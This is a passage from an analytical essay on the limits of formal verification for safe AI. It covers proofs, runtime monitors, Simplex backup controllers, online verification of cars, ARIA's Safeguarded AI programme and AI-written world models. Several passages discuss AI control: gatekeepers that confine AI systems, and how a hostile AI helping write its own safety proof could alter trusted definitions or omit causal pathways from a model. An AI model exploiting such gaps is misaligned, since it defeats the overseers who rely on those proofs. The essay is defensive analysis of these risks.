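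Manufacturers corrected the fault with software updates, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger proved the corrected protocol secure in a more detailed model that included key installation. Their work resembles a round of Clarke and colleagues' refinement procedure, in which the modeller uses a counterexample to decide what to add. But the counterexample here was a flaw in devices worldwide, and it took twelve years to appear.

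Models of computer memory usually assume that a stored bit changes only when a program writes to it. In 2014, Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues reported that heavy use of one part of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring parts. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google showed that an attacker could use this effect to take over a computer. A proof about a kernel's code can't rule out the attack, because the attacker's program never writes to the protected memory it changes.

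In 2016, researchers at KTH in Stockholm exploited another omission to defeat the protections of a verified hypervisor, a program that keeps several operating systems apart on one machine. The model used to verify it left out the cache, the small fast memory in which a processor keeps copies of recent data. In the real processor, the cache and main memory could briefly hold different values at the same address, and under unusual settings this affected what the hypervisor read. The omission had seemed safe because a cache normally affects only speed.

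### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson used NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how little of a physical mission a proof covers. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck, a commercial verification tool, on the lander's computer systems. According to Dickson, this ruled out faults in the onboard software but did not guarantee a successful landing, or even protect against a defective transistor. Since PropCheck is made for checking digital circuit designs, the proofs probably concerned the logic in the lander's chips more than its programs, which would make their coverage even narrower.

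Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

The 20% comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures*, a 2021 conference paper by Malaya Kumar Biswal and Ramesh Naidu Annavarapu. Dickson adds together two of its categories, "Failure in Computer Programming" and "Failure of Software Program", which are hard to tell apart. The total is a rough summary of past missions, not an estimate for Perseverance. About fifty missions had set out by then, so if half failed, 20% of the failures is around five spacecraft. The record also includes many Soviet probes from the 1960s, while every NASA lander since 2000 had reached the surface safely.

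Dickson's general point holds despite these doubts, and two crashes blamed on software strengthen it. Investigators think the Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its software treated a jolt from the unfolding legs as contact with the ground and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. In 2016 the European lander Schiaparelli spun faster than its designers expected, and a sensor reached the top of its range for about a second. The software then calculated that the lander was below ground and released the parachute far too early. To catch these errors, the engineers needed a model of the legs and the sensor; a proof that the programs never crash or overflow a buffer would not have helped.

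### Proofs, specifications and omissions

The cases differ in what went wrong and in whether people could have noticed it earlier.

| Case | Source of the failure | Could people have seen it earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi's partial requests | False assumption about the operating system | Yes, from its documentation |
| IronFleet's repeated requests | Specification weaker than users might expect | Yes, by testing the specification against expected uses |
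| CompCert's oversized number | Limit missing from the processor model | Yes, from the processor's manual |
| WPA2 | Key installation missing from the model | Yes, although the omission stood for twelve years |
| Hypervisor without a cache | Cache missing from the model | Partly, since caches were familiar but this effect was not |
| Memory errors | False assumption about hardware | Hardly, outside the memory industry |
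| Mars Polar Lander (no proof) | Software requirements overlooked the jolt from the legs | Yes, since tests had shown the jolt |

None of these failures came from an invalid step in a machine-checked proof, although IronFleet's tool bugs could have hidden one. Proofs that only people have checked are less reliable. OCB2, an encryption method in an international standard, had a published security proof from 2004, but in 2018 cryptographers broke the method and traced the weakness to an error in the proof. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, which confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has had them. Programmers have written several versions of Lean's core in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

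A specification has no similar cross-check, because the standard it must meet is what people want. MIT's course notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, point out that a specification can promise too little or too much. A team at the cryptography company Succinct found this kind of mistake when it used Claude to verify a proof system. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, an error in the trusted definitions weakened one theorem, even though Claude had privately proved the stronger version claimed in the team's paper. The team found most such issues only after it built a tool to help people read the definitions.

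Anthropic tested how much it helps to know what to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes tests on 21 known logic bugs, each a violation of a rule the software was supposed to follow. By writing informal proofs, Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 when researchers supplied the rule. When it instead reviewed the code as an agent, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. The model may have remembered some older bugs from training, but that would have helped it under both conditions, so it does not explain the gap.

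Reasoning is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than choosing the property and the model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) draws the same conclusion from AI-written proofs of software. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in the part that AI does not yet do, but the experiment with the 21 bugs supports their conclusion.

People must also confirm that the proof describes the system they are using. Dickson argued that the user of an online chatbot has no way to do this, since the company could be running something else. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype, partly addresses this by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. A user can check the proof in about 17 seconds. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE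 models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that their paper, their formal protocol and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. FlashProve also does not show whether a reply is safe to follow.

Most of the omissions in the table were visible to somebody before they caused trouble. This favours Skalse's side, since careful modellers could have included what was missing. But an omission is much easier to recognise after somebody has pointed it out. Thousands of engineers had access to the Wi-Fi standard, yet nobody publicly connected key installation to the proof for twelve years. The table also cannot include omissions that nobody has found yet.

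### Physical settings, people and adversaries

Software is an unusually favourable subject for partial models. A processor comes with a manual that specifies what each instruction should do, and millions of chips follow the same one. Nearly everything that reaches a program passes through a few kinds of call to the operating system, so Fonseca and colleagues could search the border between the program and its surroundings in a few hundred lines of code. Even so, Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* warns that the code people run is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions, whatever they have proved about the design. Antithesis sells software testing, but the bugs in Verdi, which implements the same Raft protocol, support this warning.

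Physical systems have no such border unless engineers build one. ACAS X comes closest because two aircraft in open sky affect each other mainly through their positions, and the proof covers only seconds. A self-driving car can encounter many more things that its model left out. Dickson notes that carmakers formally verify parts of a car's software but offer no proof that the car will not crash. The evidence from software supports using proofs for machines with few, well-understood connections to the world, but it gives little reason to expect the same success with a household robot.

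The evidence about modelling people is weaker still. The verified systems that did well mostly assumed nothing about what their users would do, which works when the property concerns memory or the order of messages. The guarantee for ACAS X depended on the pilot's cooperation. None of these cases tests a guarantee that an AI system's advice will leave people better off, so neither supporters nor critics can use them to judge how large a model of human behaviour such a guarantee would need.

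An adversary makes an omission more dangerous by deliberately causing what would rarely happen by accident. For example, flipped bits in memory were only a reliability problem until somebody worked out how to cause them on purpose.

The red team could not break seL4's isolation, and a far more capable attacker would also fail if the proof's assumptions held. Skill helps attackers find where the assumptions fail, and AI systems are quickly getting better at this. In the tests on 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one without help, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. In separate tests, Help Net Security reports, researchers used AI to find new flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. They also found one in Caliptra, a component meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved firmware. Verified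 systems rely on components of this kind.

Defenders can use the same tools to search for omissions before they release a system, but they have to find every omission that matters, while an attacker needs only one. As Metz writes in *Cyber Defence*, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

An AI system that helps write its own safety proof could also create omissions. In the library and Signal projects, people relied on AI for specifications as well as proofs. A proof checker would catch a false step from a hostile system, but it would accept a processor definition that left out an inconvenient instruction. Succinct never caught Claude taking shortcuts that would compromise the verification, but its researchers were right to spend their own effort on the definitions, because a hostile AI system would have the most reason to alter them.

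## Detecting during operation that the model has missed something

Engineers usually discover what a verified system's model left out after the omission has caused trouble. Supporters of partial models hope to find omissions sooner with a runtime monitor, a program that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions while the system runs. If the readings don't match the predictions, the monitor hands control to a safer backup.

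### From a strange reading to an alarm

The proof that the water tank never overflows assumes that the inlet valve closes when the controller tells it to. A monitor could check this in four steps:

1. Use the model to work out the range in which the next depth reading should fall. With the inlet closed, the water cannot rise.
2. Take the reading and allow for the sensor's known error.
3. If the reading is in the range, leave the controller in charge.
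4. If it is not, shut a second valve further up the pipe and call an engineer.

The monitor can detect that the model has missed something without identifying the cause. A jammed valve and rain coming through the roof both make the water rise when, according to the model, it can't, and so would a cause nobody has thought of. This partly answers Dietterich's objection about unknown factors, because people need to know only where the effects of such a factor would show up.

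The monitor also has to be quick. The controller may signal the inlet valve to close when the water is just under 9.9 m. If the valve jams at that moment, the water reaches 10 m in 30 seconds, before the controller's next reading. A monitor that reads the level accurately every ten seconds and shuts a second valve within another ten would stop the water below 9.97 m.

Some assumptions are easy to monitor. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a safety proof that holds only if at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing, which a program can check by counting. But the paper also collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on software-controlled machines, and only 8.5% of its labels for them concern sensing or perception. This gap is worrying because a monitor depends on its sensors.

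Monitors can also raise false alarms. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that a program often receives data through a software library that changes the data's format. They therefore add a second proof before deployment to show that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumptions.

Even a correct alarm may not show whether the system is in danger. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that sees an unusual image of a stop sign, which undermines a proof that the car will not crash to an unclear extent. They estimate the probability that each of the proof's assumptions holds and combine the estimates, for instance by multiplying them. They tested this on a car climbing a hill and an underwater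 vehicle following a pipeline. Given one safe run and one unsafe run, the product ranked the safe run higher about 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, compared with 70% and 80% for the better single monitor. Such warnings are useful but much less reliable than a proof.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a car must also determine what a change in its surroundings means for safety. Knowing that crashes are more common in poor visibility is not enough to determine how a particular loss of visibility affects this car. Someone therefore still has to model how fog affects the car, although the monitor does not need a model of what causes fog.

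### Keeping a way back to safety

A monitor needs a backup that can take over in time. The Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler, verified baseline controller. A decision module lets the advanced controller act only while the baseline controller could still recover. Checking only that the system is currently safe would not be enough. A car 20 metres from a wall has not crashed, but if it is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop.

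This design greatly shortens the period the verifier has to check. The verifier only has to determine whether the system would still be recoverable after the advanced controller's next action, not predict everything the controller will do on a long journey. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests looking at least two steps ahead, so that the backup can take over before the system leaves the recoverable region.

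Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the baseline controller as well. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller adds further commands that should take the system to safety.
3. The decision module uses a model of the system to check that the whole sequence stays safe, including afterwards. For a car, the sequence might end with the car parked at the roadside.
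4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence that passed.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the module never accepts an unsafe one. The module always has a safe sequence stored, because it replaces the stored sequence only with one that has passed the check.

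Mehmood and colleagues tested the black-box design in simulations of F-16 aircraft, using neural networks too unreliable to trust on their own. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. The design kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required minimum of 1,500. With fifteen aircraft crossing the same circle, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet. The check simulated a single future for each sequence, so a slight error in the flight model could have let the separation fall below the minimum. That minimum left some room for error, since a near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation below 500 feet.

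Black-box simplex protects against bad controllers but does not detect a bad model. If the wind is stronger than the model allows, the stored sequence may fail for the same reason as the new one. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes a similar point about guards that test a car's planned actions against the car's own picture of the road. It suggests adding a guard with a simpler model and its own sensor, such as automatic emergency braking that uses radar.

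A simple guard can intervene unnecessarily, however. If the main system correctly identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the guard may brake hard and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding an intermediate system that would change lanes earlier, "just in case".

### Online verification of automated driving

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to city traffic. The goal is "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead and uses simplified models that give other road users more freedom of movement than they really have.

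The car's ordinary planner proposes a route based on what other people will probably do. The safety software then works out everywhere those people could legally go, finds the last point from which the car could still escape, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there. The car may follow the route only if such a manoeuvre exists and ends in a state that stays safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place. If the software cannot verify a new route before the car reaches that point, the car carries out the manoeuvre.

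Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series car. In one, a deliberately malicious planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side as it approached a foam dummy vehicle. The safety software stopped the car just in front of the dummy.

They also ran the software on recordings of a human driver in dense traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, the software verified 6,056 of 6,157 situations, or 98.4%. About half of the other 101 were unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Of the false alarms, 61% arose because the model left out rules about right of way. Without those rules, the model included movements by other drivers that the law forbids, so the omission made the car too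 cautious rather than unsafe. The longest unnecessary intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%.

These results are good evidence for partial models, because the software doesn't need to model where other drivers are going or why. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors detect everything as soon as it comes into view. If another driver breaks the rules and hits the car, the guarantee may establish only who was to blame.

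*SanDRA* (2025) extends the approach to a car in which a large language model makes the driving decisions. The safety check computes which movements would follow the chosen action, obey the traffic rules and avoid everywhere other road users might be. It also computes emergency manoeuvres in parallel. The check therefore doesn't have to model how the language model reaches its decisions.

### Approving the system for a limited time

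*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that developers could also deploy an AI system for a fixed period. The system would then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier had approved it again. Shorter periods make each proof easier but leave less time to produce the next one. Andrew Dickson considers it a weakness that guarantees might only cover short periods, while Ammann thinks even short guarantees could be very useful.

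Renewing a proof does not alone reduce total risk. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the horizon formula gives about a 37% chance of getting through ten periods of 1,000 steps without an error, the same as a single run of 10,000 steps. The benefit comes from using observations from one period to correct the model before the next, or to refuse renewal.

Each period must also end in a state from which the system can recover. A one-week guarantee for a dam controller would be little use if the week could end with a full reservoir and a storm on the way. The proof can leave out next month's weather only if the reservoir has enough spare room for whatever water arrives before the next approval.

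### When a monitor can repair an omission

A monitor can make up for a factor the model omits only if the factor affects something the system measures, the effect appears early enough, and there is a safe fallback.

One of Pek and Althoff's experiments meets all three conditions. A simulated vehicle, initially about 45 metres from the test car, cut in front of it and braked hard. The planner had not predicted this, but the vehicle was included in the car's model of the road. The car had 3.25 seconds before it needed to act, and then swerved onto the free shoulder. The safety software's broader model covered what the planner had missed. In the jammed-valve example, by contrast, the proof's own model is wrong, but a fast monitor and a second valve can still prevent an overflow. Rain through the roof would set off the same alarm, but the second valve would not stop it, so the tank would need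 an overflow pipe.

The climate example in the 2024 paper could fail all three conditions. Suppose an AI system cools the Earth by having aircraft spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and the world model leaves out an effect on a species of plankton that nobody monitors. The first sign might be a fall in fish catches decades later, after the plankton had died out. Stopping the flights would not bring the plankton back, and could cause rapid warming if greenhouse gas levels were still high. Measuring more things would help, but people would have to guess which ones to measure before they knew about the effect.

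Underestimates of rare risks are also hard to detect before an accident happens. Suppose a model's estimated risk of a fatal crash is one in a million trips, but the true risk is one in 10,000. If nothing else looks unusual, the first evidence against the model is likely to be a fatal crash, which would happen after 10,000 trips on average. A monitor works much better when a failure has warning signs, such as brakes that gradually take longer to stop the car.

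### Whether monitoring gives up the guarantee

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". On this view, people who plan for the model to be wrong have admitted that their proof does not guarantee safety.

Ammann presents monitoring as another layer of defence against differences between the model and the world. In the comments on her post, someone who works on guaranteed safe AI compared the approach to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer has holes that other layers may cover. The commenter thought this made "guaranteed" a misnomer, but still defended the proofs because they confine errors to two places, the gap between the model and the world and the gap between the specification and what people want. Another commenter did not see the approach as Swiss cheese.

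The proof establishes only that the system is safe *if* the model is sound, and a monitor can test that condition. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore works against an unconditional guarantee but not against this conditional one. An engineer who has proved that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries still has good reason to weigh the lorries. The objection has more force against the word "guarantee", which can easily lead readers to think that nothing remains to check.

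The combined guarantee has two parts. If the model is sound, the risk of a violation is at most *ε*. If the model is wrong in a way that the monitor detects in time, the backup should keep the system safe under its own assumptions. Let *δ* again be the probability that the model is unsound. When it is, let *m* be the probability that the monitor misses the problem or reacts too late, and *f* the probability that the backup fails after a timely alarm. Then

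*P*(violation) ≤ *ε* + *δ*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*],

provided that *ε* also covers the risk from handing over after false alarms.

If *ε* is one in a million, *δ* is one in a hundred, *m* is one in ten and *f* is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in 900. Without the monitor it would be about one in a hundred. Monitoring therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about nine, but leaves it at about a thousand times the risk in the proof. The verifier cannot calculate *m* and *f* from the world model, because they describe what happens when that model is wrong. Engineers can estimate them by deliberately causing faults, but they can only cause faults that somebody has thought of. In the climate example, *m* would be close to 1, so the bound would return to about *ε* + *δ*.

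## Whether larger partial models can be built

Skalse asked why developers who can leave so much out of a small-scale model should not do the same at medium or large scale. The most direct attempt to find out is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the British funding agency ARIA. It set out to model physical systems and prove that AI systems acting in them would be safe, but ARIA changed the plan before the largest tests took place.

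### The original plan

In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keep that system within agreed limits. He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials. AI systems would help experts write a model of the "task-relevant aspects" of the world. He wanted these models to account for all the causal pathways by which a deployment might do harm. He also wanted models from different fields to fit together, since a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and a new vaccine changes the course of an epidemic.

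The plan included something close to a test of Skalse's argument. Ideally, each application area would offer the same problem at five sizes. The smallest would be almost trivial, the middle one would be routine for existing methods, and solving the largest would transform the field. A team that solved the small versions but not the large ones could have seen at what size its methods began to fail.

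Dalrymple also restricted the kinds of problems a team should take on. Scientists had to agree broadly on how the system worked and be able to measure it in enough detail, and the predictions could not depend too heavily on small differences in its starting state. He preferred problems that were hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts". Skalse's model of the human body would probably fail these conditions, and so might weather prediction, which was on Dalrymple's list of possible applications. A success would therefore have shown that larger models can be built, but not that they can cover subjects that science understands poorly.

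### How the programme changed

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It set aside £18m for a single non-profit to do the machine learning, which included training AI systems to build world models from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers. For the applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4m.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, after already funding up to five teams to write full proposals in a first phase. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the strand was meant to create, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

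ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical domains, but let the first-phase projects finish. On its programme page, ARIA again gives the pace of AI progress as the reason, and adds that this progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The demonstrations were meant to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chat services, which by then were already giving the public access to very capable AI.

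Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m to the tools and gave another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan depended heavily on such agreement. Dalrymple had hoped that competing developers and governments would confine the most capable AI systems to gatekeepers for up to 15 years if they believed this would be safe and still pay well enough.

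Under the new thesis, the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It plans to move on to physical systems such as energy and transport as the tools mature, but it ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The firewall would protect this infrastructure without a model of the electricity or the water.

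ARIA's reasons for cancelling the phase don't show whether large world models are feasible. Faster AI progress changed what was worth funding, and the poor prospects for an agreement are a political matter. The cancelled phase was never run, so critics cannot count it as a failed experiment. But supporters have lost some of the evidence they were waiting for, because the programme will no longer run the most ambitious tests.

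Dalrymple said that people get feedback much faster in information technology than in physical domains. This implies that a model of a factory or a power grid takes longer to test and correct than a model of a program, which is a reason to expect slow progress on physical models but not to think they can't be built.

Ammann also suggests that the verifier might check scientific models of subjects such as the climate and epidemics for consistency instead of correctness. A model is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. This is useful to know, but a consistent climate model can still be wrong about the climate, so consistency alone could not support the guarantee that the 2024 paper sketched for climate interventions.

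### What the applied projects produced

HASH, a software company, led the project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team used the interviews to build a library of supply-chain processes, and worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn these processes into mathematical models. HASH does not give the models' sizes or report any proofs about them.

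A post in ARIA's notebook by Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, lists what such a model might cover for a vaccine shipment that is getting too warm: the batch's location and temperature history, its remaining shelf life, the weather, journey times, demand at the destination and the available replacement stock. How much of this the verifier needs depends on the safety rule. To check that nobody delivers a batch still awaiting a quality assessment, it needs little more than the batch's records. To check that a change of route never makes overheating more likely, it also needs the weather and the roads. To check that nobody diverts stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one, it must account for the needs of other patients.

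In the interviews, planners also told HASH that they routinely correct their software by hand for things it leaves out, such as expected tariffs that nobody has entered yet. The planners know well what the software leaves out, but much of their knowledge is unwritten, and HASH found that companies seldom record why they made a decision. A modeller can recover some of this knowledge by asking, but that is slow, and the planners may not think to mention everything.

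*SDCPNs* (ARIA, September 2026) gives sizes for three other models. They are extended Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving between places. A token might stand for a tanker and a place for its depot. The extensions let tokens carry data, events happen after random delays, and quantities such as pressure change continuously. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed this kind of net in the early 2000s to estimate the chance of mid-air collisions.

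| Model | What it includes | What ARIA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gas supply, first version | One customer's tank, holding up to 54 units, and one tanker | The tank never fills completely; a different reordering rule can freeze the system |
| Gas supply, later versions | Up to three customers and three tankers, then continuous levels and pressure | Simulation |
| Truck fleet | Eight trucks with 19 data fields each, three types of route and one depot | Simulation |
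| Chip factory | 16 machine chambers, 28 production steps, three kinds of product and up to 50 batches at once | Simulation |

In the first gas model, the supplier sends 12 units when the tank falls to 15, and may have two loads on order at once. Even if both arrive before the customer uses any more, the tank reaches only 39 units, so it cannot fill up. The alternative rule, to reorder whenever the customer has drawn 8 units, ignores the gas that boils away. If the customer draws 7 units from a tank of 42 and the other 35 boil off, the tank is empty but the count never reaches 8, so no order goes out.

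At the rates in ARIA's timed version, the customer draws five units of gas for every one that boils off, so a simulation would almost never show this failure. But if the customer closed the plant for two weeks, boil-off of about 0.16 units an hour would empty a 42-unit tank in 11 days, and the plant would reopen with no gas and no delivery on the way. The simulation misses this case because someone assumed that the customer uses gas at a steady rate. The check that allowed events in any order covers it, even though nobody modeled plant closures.

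That kind of exhaustive check works only when the model has finitely many states, so it doesn't apply directly when levels and pressures vary continuously. ARIA describes extending formal guarantees to continuous models with randomness as an open research problem, and other teams in the programme are working on it. For now, only the smaller models in the table have proofs.

The chip-factory model understates the real factory's output because it does not let workers split a batch to repair part of it, but ARIA argues that its comparisons between maintenance policies are still valid. That may be all a manager needs to choose between two policies. A safety guarantee, however, has to keep an actual risk below a stated number, so an error that affects every policy equally could still make the guarantee false.

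The programme's energy project has published work on a harder physical system. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, the project ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and studied how to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain's grid will have to absorb. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) train a separate neural network for each device. Once in use, each network receives information only about its own device's surroundings and does not communicate with the others. The training includes a model of how alternating current flows through a local grid, so the networks learn to stay within the grid's limits.

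Training the networks to respect a limit does not prove that they will never exceed it. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists this method and a study of data centres that adjust their power use to steady the grid, and describes neither as a formal proof. Although the verification is missing, the grid model is encouraging for Skalse, because electrical engineers already had equations for power flow that leave out why people charge their cars.

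### World models written by AI systems

Supporters have long expected AI systems to do much of the modelling. In a post about the May 2026 thesis, Vilkinsons noted that the programme had stepped back from training AI systems for this purpose, though HASH was continuing its own work. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside the programme.

An early example is WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis described in 2024. The system uses a language model to write a Python program that predicts what each action will do. It then tries actions in the environment and rewrites the program when a prediction is wrong. WorldCoder learned simple grid puzzles and household tasks in a text-based simulator from far less experience than standard reinforcement learning needs. People can read the program, which they cannot usefully do with a neural network's weights.

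WorldCoder also favors programs in which the goal is reachable, because this optimism encourages the agent to explore. A safety model needs the opposite bias. If nobody knows whether a door is locked, assuming that it will open is useful for exploration, but a verifier has to allow for both possibilities.

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave a language model the written rules of a game and some sample play, and had it write a program that simulates the game. A search algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The researchers tested this method on ten games, including four invented for the study. In nine of the ten, it did as well as or better than the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. The researchers checked the programs against recorded play but did not prove them correct, so a search algorithm might still exploit errors in them.

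Games also have written rules that cover every case. So, largely, do processors, the subject of the most impressive AI-written world models so far. The AI agents that verified Signal's encryption library wrote their own definitions of the processor and operating system, which shows that AI systems can write a detailed world model and use it in a very long proof. But the agents were formalising something that engineers had designed and documented, and no comparable documentation exists for a supply chain or an organ such as the liver.

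### Models of cells and the human body

Skalse's example of a larger model was a simulation of the human body that could check new drugs. The most complete models of living things describe bacteria. In 2012 Markus Covert's group at Stanford published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. The group combined 28 smaller models of processes such as metabolism and the copying of DNA. It was an early success for building a large model from parts.

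In 2025, the Illinois group whose 20-minute simulation Dickson cited reported simulating a complete cell cycle of about 100 minutes, from growth to division, in a bacterium with fewer than 500 genes. The results matched several laboratory measurements, including the time the cell takes to double. The simulated time grew about fivefold within three years, but a human cell has some 20,000 protein-coding genes, and a drug affects many kinds of cell at once.

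AI models can be trained on data from human cells without anyone having to describe each process. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well five large pretrained models and two other neural networks predict changes in a cell's activity when scientists alter its genes. None predicted better than deliberately simple baselines. Newer models may well do better, but a verifier would also need to know how wrong such a model could be about a drug unlike any in its training data.

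Models of one organ or one process are much closer to practical use, as Skalse's phrase "narrow but deep" would suggest. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 300 virtual patients, in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator models meals, blood sugar and insulin but leaves out most of the body. Regulators used it to decide whether trials in people could begin, so those trials could still reveal what it had missed.

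In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues at Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells to predict which ones cause dangerous changes in heart rhythm. Their predictions were right about 89% of the time, more often than comparable tests on animals. This is a very useful result from a model of a tiny part of the body, but the model was still wrong about roughly seven of the 62 drugs, and it covered only one kind of harm in one organ.

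To use such a model in a proof, modellers would have to widen its predictions enough to cover every error, which requires a bound on its errors for untested drugs. So far, models of the body support Skalse's claim that a useful model can be narrow, but none has the error bound that his verifier would need.

### Who decides what is relevant

AI systems are reducing the work needed to produce proofs much faster than they are making world models reliable. Ammann argues in the May 2026 thesis that as proof search scales up, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A proof checker cannot detect that the model leaves out a relevant factor, such as the weather.

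Making proofs easier to produce lowers *ε*, the risk inside the model, but not *δ*, the chance that the model is unsound. It may even raise *δ* in practice, if developers can then prove things about models too large for anyone to have time to read. In the Signal project, the agents flagged one percent of the code, about 65,000 lines, for human review, and choosing the right lines takes judgement.

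Ammann's programme is therefore funding tools that would alert reviewers to edge cases and hidden assumptions, and help experts write down knowledge they have never recorded. HASH has already built an AI assistant that questions users about a system while they model it, to reduce the chance that they leave out something important. These tools make it more likely that someone will mention a condition the model would otherwise omit, but they do not solve the qualification problem.

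Some omissions come from value judgments rather than factual errors. HASH's proposed model for planning production includes how important each medicine is to the business and to its customers. Suppose a company ranks a cheap drug for a rare disease near the bottom. An AI system could then satisfy every rule while the patients who need that drug go without, because the ranking permits it. The proof would still be valid, and the model might describe the factories perfectly.

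The choice of relevant factors thus depends partly on whose losses count, and mathematicians have no special authority to decide that. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications, and lists the question of how to combine their preferences as an open problem. In the supply-chain case, patients and pharmacists may be best placed to notice an omission, but they would never see the model.

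### Whether AI assistance comes in time

Ammann hopes that AI assistants will let experts build models that would otherwise take far too long. Dickson replies that such help would come too late, since AI systems able to solve problems this hard would already pose the threats that people want protection from.

The history of Safeguarded AI partly supports Dickson. Dalrymple's original plan needed time for physical demonstrations to persuade the world to use gatekeepers, but general-purpose AI became powerful and widely available before they could do so. This progress in AI was supposed to help with the modelling, but it also left too little time for it.

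For software, however, AI help has arrived while it is still useful. The proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries remove some of the flaws that a powerful AI system could exploit, though they don't make such a system safe in general. Dickson's argument assumes that the help comes all at once, at the level of ability where the danger begins. But it has come earlier for code than for biology, and a formal model finished late can still protect against later AI systems.

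Ammann's plan also assumes that AI systems can speed up the work without anyone having to trust them blindly. This assumption is safer for proofs than for models, because a hostile system could deliberately leave a causal pathway out of a model of a power grid. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI systems can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and lists whether they will remain steerable through 2030 as an open question.

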